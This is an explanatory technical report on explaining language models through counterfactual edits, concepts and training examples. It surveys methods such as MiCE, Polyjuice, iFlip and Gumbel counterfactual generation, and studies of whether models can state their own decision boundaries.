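# Counterfactual, concept-based and example-based explanations of language models

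## What it means to explain a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and estimates which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do programs that sort job applications or check claims against evidence. The rules by which a model answers come from a training procedure, not from developers. The procedure extracts them from a very large collection of text and stores them as numbers, and nobody can tell why a given text led to a given answer just by reading these numbers.

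This report covers three of the many ways researchers have devised to explain a language model's answer. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the input for which the model gives a different answer. A concept-based explanation shows how the answer is influenced by a property that people can name, such as gender or work experience. An example-based explanation identifies other cases, often documents from the training data, that the answer depends on.

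### What a language model computes

A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers, called weights, and mixes information between positions in the text, so the list for "bank" comes out differently beside "river" than beside "loan". Most current models do this with an architecture called the transformer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a transformer computes how strongly the tokens relate to one another and replaces each token's numbers with a weighted sum over the sequence. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. A developer who wants a classifier can compare the probabilities of, say, "accept" and "reject".

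Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same after training. The training data shaped the weights, but the model does not look anything up in that data when it answers.

A gradient gives, for each number that enters a calculation, the rate at which the result would change if that number increased very slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training uses gradients to work out which way to move each weight to reduce the error between the model's prediction and the word that actually came next, then moves all the weights a little and repeats. Explanation methods also take gradients with respect to the input. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that a large value marks a part of the input to which the output is sensitive. However, gradients are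 reliable only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is too large a change.

### A screening model small enough to read

Suppose an employer screens applicants with a model that takes two facts about each of them and accepts when

years of experience + 3 × degree ≥ 6,

where "degree" is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. An applicant has 4 years of experience and no degree. Her score is 4, and the model rejects her.

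The input is her years of experience and whether she has a degree. The weights are 1 for years and 3 for a degree, the threshold is 6, and her score of 4 is the only activation. We assume that a developer fitted these three numbers to the employer's past hiring decisions, which are the training data. The gradient of the score is 1 for years and 3 for a degree. The gradient of the yes-or-no answer is zero almost everywhere; for example, one more month of experience would not change the answer for an applicant with four years. The answer changes from no to yes where the score reaches 6, and this line between accepted and rejected inputs is the model's decision boundary.

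Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that in a weighted sum like this, the sign and size of each weight show the direction and strength of a feature's influence. They add that the weights are harder to interpret when features are correlated, for instance if graduates tended to have fewer years of work experience. A language model that screens real applications takes a whole CV as its input. It may have billions of weights, none of them labelled "degree", and the degree may appear in the CV as "BSc" or as "read physics at Leeds". The toy model is useful because its rule is visible, so anyone can check a proposed explanation against it.

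### Explanation and understanding

From here on, an explanation means an answer to a question about why an output occurred. Such questions usually involve a contrast. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on findings from the social sciences, treats why-questions as contrastive throughout. For example, an applicant wants to know why the model rejected her rather than accepted her. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, also include the audience, defining explanation as extracting an insight into some mechanism of the system and communicating it in terms its recipients understand.

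The philosopher James Woodward developed an account of good explanations that fits the present case closely. In the version given in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003), an explanation derives the outcome from some facts (years = 4, degree = 0) and a generalisation that connects them to the outcome (the scoring rule). The generalisation need not be a law of nature, but it must also hold for at least some changes to the facts that would have produced a different outcome. In the paper's example, which has the same form as the screening rule, a plant's height is a weighted sum of the water and fertiliser it gets, plus unknown error. This formula gives the extra growth that extra water would have brought, so it explains the height, though rather shallowly.

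These changes are interventions, meaning they affect the outcome only through the variable under study. Watering a plant with a high-pressure hose that damages the stem is not an intervention in this sense, and neither is an edit that adds a degree to a CV but also makes the whole document sound more polished.

An explanation of this kind answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", which separates relevant factors from irrelevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. The applicant's name is equally irrelevant to the screening rule. Medicine's standard way to answer such questions is the controlled drug trial, an example discussed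 in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Woodward's book *Making Things Happen*. Doctors have to compare different patients because nobody can both treat and not treat the same one, but anyone with access to a language model can run it on both versions of a text.

Understanding is the ability to say what would have happened had things been different. It can be partial, and a single counterfactual provides little of it. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021), which adopts Woodward's account, gives the example of Mr Jones, who is told that a salary of $35,000 would have changed the decision. He cannot tell whether the system ignored every salary below that figure, or whether $34,000 would have been enough had he also enrolled on an MBA. Similarly, an applicant who hears only that six years of experience would have got her through learns nothing about how a degree would have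 affected the decision.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake object that on Woodward's account the most detailed explanation is always the best, because it answers the most what-if questions. For a language model, the most detailed explanation would be the complete list of weights. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that scores explanations by how well they help to predict a model's behavior, describes almost exactly this case. A method could copy the model's weights and so reproduce every answer, while conveying almost nothing about how the model works. Defining understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions avoids this objection only if the ability must belong to a person, who can answer them without running the model.

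That person doesn't have to be able to work out the model's whole answer. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a model that adds up weights for thousands of words. Few people could do the sum in their heads, but anybody can look up one word's weight and see how leaving that word out would change the total. Someone who can predict the output can always predict the effect of a change, but being able to predict the effect of a change doesn't guarantee being able to predict the output.

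### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation can misdescribe the model or fail to help the reader understand it, and researchers long conflated these two failings. Sun (2026) restates the distinction in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what determines the model's output. If the employer tells the rejected applicant that her covering letter was weak, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds, because the rule does not take the letter as input. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies and so will differ from the model on some inputs, which a determined critic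 will find. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular task or region of inputs.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge. They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's true reasons would not need the explanation.

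Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's answers on other inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to give consistent accounts of themselves, uses a deliberately crude example in which a model's explanation is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, anyone can predict that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer a dangerous one that avoids the word.

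In *ConSim* (2025), a person or a second language model studies an explanation along with some of the explained model's answers, then guesses that model's answers to new inputs. The score is the share of correct guesses. Sometimes a reader has no basis for a guess. An applicant who learns only that she had "too little experience" cannot predict the outcome for someone with five years' experience. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore distinguishes an explanation's generality, meaning how far it applies beyond the original input, from its precision, meaning whether the expectations it creates match the model's behaviour.

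The relationship between simulatability and faithfulness is less settled than the definitions suggest. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness, and so as a move away from internal faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which people or language models make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts better prediction as evidence of faithfulness. In its experiments, the best-performing models' explanations of their own behavior corrected about a third of the mistakes that other models made when predicting that behavior.

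A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg does not rule out this last step, although it seems to at first. Their imaginary system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they can tell from the nicer-looking highlights when to trust the model, yet the highlights have no connection with how the model decided. But these people improve at their own task, which is different from predicting the model. Some existing tests of faithfulness do involve predicting the model. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to an assumption which implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's, but they leave open whether the assumption is sound.

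If an explanation is meant to predict a model's behaviour, failed predictions count against its faithfulness, while successful ones are weaker evidence for it. For example, the explanation that the screening model accepts people over thirty could predict its decisions very well among applicants who all started work at about the same age. But it would fail for a forty-five-year-old without a degree who had just changed careers. A good score is therefore stronger evidence of faithfulness if the test included applicants like him.

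### Three questions about one rejection

The rejected applicant might ask what would have changed the answer. A degree would have raised her score to 7, and two more years of experience would have raised it to 6, so either would have been enough. For a real language model, answering the same question requires searching through possible rewordings of the text.

She might ask instead how much a degree matters. A degree always adds 3 points to the score, but it changes the decision only for applicants with at least three but fewer than six years of experience. The effect for one applicant can therefore differ greatly from the average over many, so anyone measuring concept effects has to specify which of the two they are estimating.

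She might also ask which past cases led the model to learn this rule. She can't work that out from the rule itself, because many different sets of hiring decisions could have produced the same three numbers. To find out which cases raised the threshold to 6, she has to go back to the training data and ask how the model would have turned out without a given case.

These questions correspond to counterfactual, concept-based and example-based explanation. Surveys of the field group the methods differently. Zhao and colleagues class counterfactuals as example-based explanations, along with adversarial examples (small edits crafted to make a model err) and the influence of training data, because all of them work through individual instances. They class concept-based methods as global explanations, which describe a whole model, rather than local ones, which concern a single answer. Calderon and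 Reichart put edited texts that flip an answer in the same family as edited texts that measure a concept's effect. They put models with a concept bottleneck, a built-in layer of named concept scores, in another family, and none of their seven families is devoted to training data. Zhao and colleagues treat data influence as local, but Atakishiyev and colleagues report that a survey by Singh and colleagues lists it as global.

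This reference separates counterfactuals from training examples because they go wrong in different ways and need different tests, although an edited CV and an old job application are both concrete cases that a person can read. To check the edited CV, one runs the model on it and sees whether the answer changes. To check whether the old application influenced the answer, one would have to remove it from the training data and train the model again. A claim about a concept, such as how much degrees matter, needs a comparison across texts that differ in that respect and, ideally, in no other. These categories overlap somewhat, since one way to estimate a concept's effect is to write counterfactual texts and compare the model's outputs. In such cases, this reference classifies the method by the question it is used to answer.

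This report discusses three related approaches only for comparison. Word-level importance scores, which Sun calls highlight explanations, give each input token a number for its contribution to the answer. Circuit analysis traces which neurons, layers and connections carry out a computation. Representation reading typically trains a small classifier to recover a property from the model's activations. This can show that the information is present, but Calderon and Reichart caution that it does not show whether the model uses it.

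## Finding the smallest change to an input that alters the answer

A rejected applicant who asks what would have changed the answer is asking for a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that everyone who receives an automated decision should get one. Their example is a bank customer who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told she would have got it on £45,000. She can act on that, or dispute the figure, without knowing how the model works.

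### What counts as a counterfactual explanation

Write x for the original input, f(x) for the model's answer to it, and d for some measure of the distance between two inputs. A counterfactual explanation is the input x′ closest to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). If the model can give more than two answers, the person asking has to choose the one she wants to compare, y′, and the task becomes

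minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′.

The explanation depends on which alternative answer y′ is chosen. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) give the example of a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" would change the answer to "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" would change it to "in the laundry hamper".

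A proposed counterfactual can fail in several ways. With one more year of experience, the applicant's score would be 5 and the screening model would still reject her, so this change is not valid. Five more years would get her accepted, but two would be enough, so the five-year change is valid but not minimal. Two thirds of a degree would bring her score to exactly 6 and is a smaller change than a whole degree, but it is not natural because the degree field only ever holds 0 or 1. Naturalness means that x′ could really occur as an input or, if it is a text, that it reads like ordinary writing of its kind. Many papers call this plausibility, which is confusing because the same word also describes how convincing an explanation seems.

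A counterfactual explanation differs from an adversarial example mainly in that its altered input looks natural. The mathematics is the same. Wachter and colleagues point out that, given a suitable distance measure, finding the smallest change that makes an image classifier switch labels amounts to finding a counterfactual. A person can barely see the changes in an adversarial image, and the classifier's answer apparently changes so drastically because the altered images lie just outside the range of real ones. For text, Calderon and Reichart mention typos, extra spaces and punctuation. If an extra space turned the applicant's rejection into an acceptance, that would be a worrying fact about the model, but she would learn nothing about which of her qualifications counted.

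A corrected input is something else again. Suppose the employer typed 4 years where the application said 5. Fixing the record makes the input accurate, but the model still rejects her. Researchers also rewrite texts so that the *right* answer changes, and then use the rewrites as training data. *AutoCAD* (2022) describes how annotators do this by hand, at considerable expense. If a model misreads such a rewrite and gives the same answer as before, the rewrite may be excellent training data, but it is not a valid counterfactual for that model. (Rewriting a text to see how much one chosen concept matters is a different exercise, because there the change comes first and the answer may or may not move.)

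### Which change is the smallest?

Either two more years of experience or a degree would be enough, but which is the smaller change depends on how one measures distance.

| Distance measure | Two more years | A degree | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of altered fields | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Sum of the changes as recorded | 2 | 1 | Degree |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its field's range (ten years; 1) | 0.2 | 1 | Years |

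The second measure favours the degree only because the employer records experience in years. If the employer recorded it in decades, the extra experience would count as 0.2, and the measure would favour that change instead. Dividing by the range removes this dependence on units but makes the result depend on how varied the applicants are. All three measures are defensible, and the model is the same throughout, so the toy applicant has no single correct counterfactual explanation.

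Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average predicted grade. One student had earlier grades of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, and the network predicted an above-average result. With plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had an exam score of 45.9 and earlier grades of −1.6, which is impossible. Exam scores span a much wider range than grades, so squared distance heavily penalized any useful change to them. The researchers then divided each change by the typical spread of that feature and added up the absolute values. The nearest counterfactual then had an exam score of 32.4, with earlier grades unchanged.

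Their search also returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, so they ran it with race fixed at each value and kept the closer result. The counterfactuals for the Black students in their examples then changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, but race could still have affected their predictions, because each counterfactual is only one way to cross the decision boundary.

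The closest counterfactual may also be useless to the person who receives it. An applicant who cannot afford to study would rather hear about the two years, even if studying is the smaller change by the chosen distance measure. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly for how easily they could make the changes.

### Why text needs its own search methods

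For numerical inputs the search is fairly easy. Wachter and colleagues start from a random x′ and adjust it step by step to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the target y′, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The weight λ is raised until the model's output is close enough to y′. Different random starts can lead to different counterfactuals, which is one way to get the recommended variety.

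Words cannot be changed gradually like this, since there is no input halfway between "liked" and "hated". Testing every edit is also impractical, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 200-word text allows about 6 million single-word replacements and about 18 trillion double ones. Methods for text therefore need a way to guess which edits are worth testing.

### Masking and refilling words

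MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, uses an "editor", a language model that fills gaps in a text. MiCE first trains the editor on the classifier's task. For each training text, it computes the gradient of the classifier's score for the text's label with respect to each token, blanks out the tokens with the largest gradients, and puts the label in front of the text. The editor is trained to restore the missing words, so it learns which words tend to go with a label such as "positive" for a film review.

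To explain the classifier's answer to a new text, MiCE puts the *other* label in front and proceeds as follows:

1. It blanks out a share of the text, again choosing the tokens with the largest gradients.
2. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. The classifier labels each version.
4. If a version has flipped the answer, MiCE tries blanking out less, and otherwise more, narrowing down the share in four steps.

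If nothing has worked, it starts another round from the three most promising versions, and gives up after three rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers for film reviews, newsgroup topics and multiple-choice reading questions. One standard version flipped 100%, 99% and 92% of the answers respectively. Its edits, counting insertions, deletions and replacements, averaged 17%, 26% and 33% of the original's words. When they chose the words to blank out at random instead of by gradient, the average edit to film reviews rose from 17% to 26%, so the gradients help find words that affect the classifier's answer. Without labels in front of the text, the average rose to 37%.

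Editing seventeen per cent of a typical review still means changing around thirty or forty words, and a reader can't tell which of those changes were necessary. MiCE also can't prove that a smaller edit would have failed. A valid counterfactual shows that the decision boundary is at most as far away as the edited input, and it may be much closer.

### A trained rewriter

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021, rewrites sentences without using the model being explained. Its developers collected pairs of sentences from existing datasets, each made up of a sentence and an altered version of it, and trained the language model GPT-2 to produce the altered version from the original. They also gave it a code for the type of change, such as negation or deletion. A user supplies a sentence and, optionally, a code. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022)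 notes that the user can also replace a word or phrase with a blank to show where the edit should go. In that paper's trials, some of the rewrites still contained blank markers.

To explain a model with these rewrites, someone must run the model on them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes generating many rewrites and keeping those that change the model's prediction the most. The same rewriter can therefore be used with any number of models, but it isn't guided towards any particular model's decision boundary. *TIGTEC* (2023), which proposes a competing method, criticises Polyjuice for having to learn from existing counterfactuals, and says that many classification tasks have none.

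### How five methods compared in 2024

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) tried to explain two classifiers based on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), and the other predicted whether a sentence contained the answer to a question (QNLI). The researchers used 1,000 examples from each dataset.

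Polyjuice was one of their five methods. HotFlip, an adversarial method from 2018, uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, whether or not the result makes sense. CLOSS (2021) also uses gradients, but only considers replacements that a language model rates as likely in context. FIZLE (2024) asks a general-purpose language model, here GPT-4-Turbo, for a small edit that flips the label. Its "guided" version first asks the model to identify the important words.

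In the table, "flipped" is the share of rewrites that changed the classifier's answer. Similarity is 1 for an unchanged text and falls as the edits grow. Perplexity measures how badly GPT-2 predicts the text, so a lower figure means more ordinary prose.

| Method | SST-2: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
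| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE (naive) | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE (guided) | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

CLOSS was the most reliable at flipping answers, while Polyjuice and FIZLE wrote more natural text. FIZLE did surprisingly well on film reviews given that it cannot access the classifier's gradients. It failed more than half the time on QNLI, where McAleese and Keane suggest that a method without gradients cannot always identify the tokens the classifier relies on. Polyjuice's figures should be read with caution. Its rewrites of film reviews read smoothly partly because they differed so much from the originals, and on QNLI it often returned only a question, so the experimenters had to reattach the answer. McAleese and Keane recommend combining gradients with language models.

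### Revising after feedback

FIZLE makes a single attempt and never checks whether it worked. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, add the check. Their method, iFlip, has four steps:

1. The explained model labels the original text, and iFlip sets a different label as the target.
2. A language model writes a candidate counterfactual.
3. The explained model labels the candidate. If this is the target label, the procedure stops.
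4. Otherwise the language model receives its failed attempt with some feedback and revises it, up to a fixed number of times.

The feedback can be the explained model's confidence in its label, a list of words with high importance scores, or the language model's critique of its own attempt.

Wang and colleagues again explained BERT classifiers, this time for film reviews, news topics and the logical relation between a premise and a hypothesis. Averaged over all settings, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of three earlier methods, and similarity to the original was 4.95% lower. This similarity score is based on numerical summaries of the texts' meanings, not on the number of edits, so it can't be compared with the scores above.

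iFlip's loss of similarity to the original text was much larger on news articles than on average. With the largest of the three language models tested and written critiques as feedback, iFlip flipped 90% of the news labels, while FIZLE flipped 42%. But iFlip's edited articles had a similarity score of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for FIZLE. When the same version of iFlip could edit only the premise of a sentence pair, it failed to flip the label 43% of the time.

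Much of the improvement seems to come from checking and retrying, and less from the content of the feedback. With the smallest language model, the best earlier method flipped 51% of news labels, while iFlip flipped 74% without feedback. Written critiques barely changed that figure, but feedback that pointed to random words raised it to 79%. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further revision sometimes undid it.

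Three people then rated counterfactuals for ten news articles on a six-point scale. iFlip averaged 5.1 for how completely the counterfactual explained the decision, compared with 3.3 for FIZLE and 2.8 for CGG, a method that gives the language model the words that matter most. The gaps in overall satisfaction and feasibility were similar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is very small. The ratings are evidence only of plausibility, because nobody asked the raters to predict how the classifier would label other texts.

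All these methods can test each candidate with a classifier outside the rewriting process. A model that writes counterfactuals about its own answers may have to do so without such a test.

### When the answer is a sampled text

A classifier returns a label, but a chat assistant may return several paragraphs, and almost any change to the prompt will alter some word of the reply. One solution is to ask a yes-or-no question about the reply, such as whether the assistant recommended an applicant, and look for the smallest edit to the prompt that changes the answer.

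Chance is harder to deal with. An assistant usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Suppose an assistant calls the applicant "weak", then calls her "strong" after somebody adds a degree to her CV. The change may be due to the degree or to random sampling.

Running both prompts many times would show how the degree shifts the probabilities, but not what would have happened to this particular reply. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, take this distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention means changing the system and drawing new outcomes from it, while a counterfactual is how one past outcome would have differed if everything else, including luck, had stayed the same.

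To hold luck constant, they describe sampling as a fixed score plus random noise. A language model computes a score s for every possible next token, and the probability of token i is

exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

One way to sample with these probabilities is to add a separate random number to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the formula gives. Once the random numbers are known, the scores determine which token is chosen.

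Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "strong" and 1.0 for "weak", which gives "strong" a probability of 73%. The noise is 0.1 for "strong" and 1.4 for "weak", so the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the assistant writes "weak". Adding the degree to the CV raises the score for "strong" to 2.6. With the same noise, the totals are 2.7 and 2.4, and the assistant writes "strong", so the degree made the difference in this case. A rerun with fresh noise could not have shown this, because even the unedited CV would have produced "strong" 73% of the time.

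Anyone who runs the model this way can record the noise. For an existing text, we have to infer the noise, knowing only that each chosen token had the highest total at its position. Ravfogel and colleagues' algorithm draws a possible value for that highest total, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the scores from the totals to get the noise. Each run gives different noise that fits the text equally well, so an existing text has a range of possible counterfactuals.

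They used the method to study changes to models, although it also allows changes to earlier words in a text. In one experiment they edited GPT2-XL's weights so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences about the museum with the noise held constant. Only 54.6% of the new sentences put the Louvre in Rome, and the rest still said Paris. Other details also changed. For example, one original sentence says Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and its counterfactual says Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. There was no reason for the edit to change sentences that began with the opening words of random Wikipedia sentences, but their edit distance was still 10–15%. The Louvre edit was among the most precise they tested.

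Since the noise was the same, the edit must have caused these differences, but not all of them are direct effects. A single different token changes the context for every later one, so small differences accumulate. The noise is also tied to positions in the text, so if the counterfactual has one extra word near the beginning, every later word gets the noise that originally applied to its neighbour.

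The method tests a change that somebody has already chosen. Finding the smallest change to a prompt that would have altered a reply still requires a search like those of MiCE or iFlip. The recovered noise may help keep the new text close to the old one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, uses the noise as an adjustable control over this closeness.

The randomness in choosing tokens can also be described in more than one way. A program could instead draw a single random number between 0 and 1, divide that interval among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and pick the token whose section contains the number. Every token would be exactly as likely as with Gumbel noise. But if a change to the prompt shifted the sections, the new token could depend on the order in which the program had arranged them, so the counterfactual reply could differ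 from the one that Gumbel noise gives. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the model's probabilities are not enough to determine which description is right. They defend theirs because it is simple and has precedent, as researchers have long modelled human choices as fixed scores plus noise.

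## Whether a model can say what would change its own answer

Methods such as MiCE and iFlip run the explained model repeatedly until an edit flips its answer. A user of a chat assistant can instead ask it what would have changed the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of an assistant that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. When his doctor asks what would have to be different for the risk to be low, the assistant replies that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual, a counterfactual explanation that a model writes for its own answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) note in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that part of the appeal is getting an explanation without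 computing gradients or solving an optimisation problem.

### Why the check needs a fresh context

To test the assistant's claim, the doctor has to enter the same patient with a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation. The old one contains the first answer and the assistant's prediction that the revised patient would get a different one, and both can influence its next answer. The assistant might answer "low risk" only because it has just written that it would. A colleague who enters a similar patient tomorrow won't have that history in the conversation. Mayne and colleagues therefore count a self-generated counterfactual as valid only if the answer changes in a new context.

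### Three tasks small enough to map completely

Minimality is harder to measure because it requires finding the nearest valid counterfactual, and an ordinary text allows too many edits to test them all. Mayne and colleagues used tasks with so few possible inputs that they could test each model on every one.

| Task | Facts in the input | Question | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age, education | Above $50,000 a year? | 1,920 |
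| House prices | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | Above $1.5 million? | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | Does the patient have it? | 1,936 |

A model's answers to all the inputs give its complete decision boundary for the task. They also provide the fresh-context check, since the researchers could look up how the model had answered the revised input when it was given alone. The model doesn't need to be right about incomes or house prices here, because the counterfactual only has to match the model's own answers.

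The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. One prompt asked for a revised input that would have changed the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision, measured by the average change over all features, each scaled by its range. The "excess distance" of a valid counterfactual is how much farther it is from the original than the nearest valid one. For the job applicant, if experience ranges over ten years, five more years is a distance of 0.25. If the nearest valid counterfactual is two more years, a distance of 0.1, then proposing five gives an excess distance of 0.15.

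In the next table, validity is the average for the seven models, and the excess distance is o3's.

| Task | Validity, plain prompt | Validity, minimal prompt | o3's excess, plain | o3's excess, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

With the plain prompt, all of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but on the heart disease task they overshot the nearest one by half the span of the data. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it returned the largest house allowed. That answer works for almost any starting point, so it gives the user little idea of where the boundary lies. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals were the nearest possible.

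The minimal prompt raised this share to 14.9%, but most of the edits were now too small to change the answer. Such edits are more harmful than unnecessarily large ones because they mislead the user about the model. For example, a doctor might be told that lowering a patient's blood pressure to 110 would have changed the answer. This is true if the boundary is at 120, even though a smaller reduction would have been enough, but false if the boundary is at 105.

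The low excess distances under the minimal prompt overstate how well the models did, because the measure covers only valid counterfactuals, and a very small edit is valid only when the original input was already close to the boundary. Still, when o3's minimal edit was valid, it was the nearest counterfactual more than half the time.

No model combined high validity with small edits on any of the tasks, and the more capable ones had no clear advantage. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on incomes under the minimal prompt, at 67%, but only 18% on house prices. Mayne and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with twenty rewordings of each request and with three other distance measures, and the trade-off between validity and minimality remained.

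### Why the small edits fail

Unstable answers can account for only a small part of the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task. If a model's answers varied with the phrasing of the question or from one run to the next, the boundary would move, and a well-chosen counterfactual could fail by chance. Mayne and colleagues tested this by asking the model the income question in 50 different wordings, with random sampling switched on. The answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had failed originally also failed under all 50 wordings.

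Arithmetic isn't the main obstacle either. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest to it. o3 chose correctly every time and the two DeepSeek models at least 98% of the time, yet all three failed at minimal counterfactuals. The calculation may have held back four other models, which chose correctly only 58–72% of the time.

That leaves self-prediction. To find the smallest sufficient edit without running itself, a model has to predict how it would answer inputs it has not seen. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before answering about house prices, and found no explicit attempt to do this. In one example, the model had to bring an 8,000-square-foot house below the threshold. It reasoned that larger homes cost more, that 500 square feet might be too extreme and that something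 like 2,000 would be more reasonable. This is reasoning about the housing market, not about the model's own answers. (Written reasoning may leave out some of what a model computes, so its silence is not conclusive.)

The researchers then told the model to propose a revision, predict how it would answer that revision in a new context, adjust the revision based on the prediction, and try at least five candidates. The model followed the procedure, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance increased from 0.025 to 0.033. Many of the model's predictions of its own answers seemed to be wrong, although nobody measured how many.

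### Larger models flip more answers

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with ordinary text. The study tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether a film review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another, made a minimal edit intended to change its answer, and then classified the edited text.

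On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA model flipped its own answer 4% of the time and the largest 89%, averaged over three prompts. For Qwen the figures were 12% and 87%. A regression over both tasks estimated a gain of 11.9 percentage points for each doubling of model size. But the gain levelled off among the larger LLaMA models, as the one with 8 billion parameters flipped 90% of its film review labels, slightly more than the one with 70 billion.

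These results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, because a flip rate does not measure overshooting. By this measure, o3 would have scored 100% with the plain prompt, even though its answers included the largest possible houses. In one example from Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts, the model rewrites a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging so that it calls the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The label flips, but changing two of the three criticisms might have been enough.

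Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited texts were to the originals. With the plain prompt, the largest Qwen model's edits to film reviews had an average edit distance of 22% of the text's length. As with MiCE, some of the editing may have been unnecessary, and the researchers do not claim that the edits are the smallest possible.

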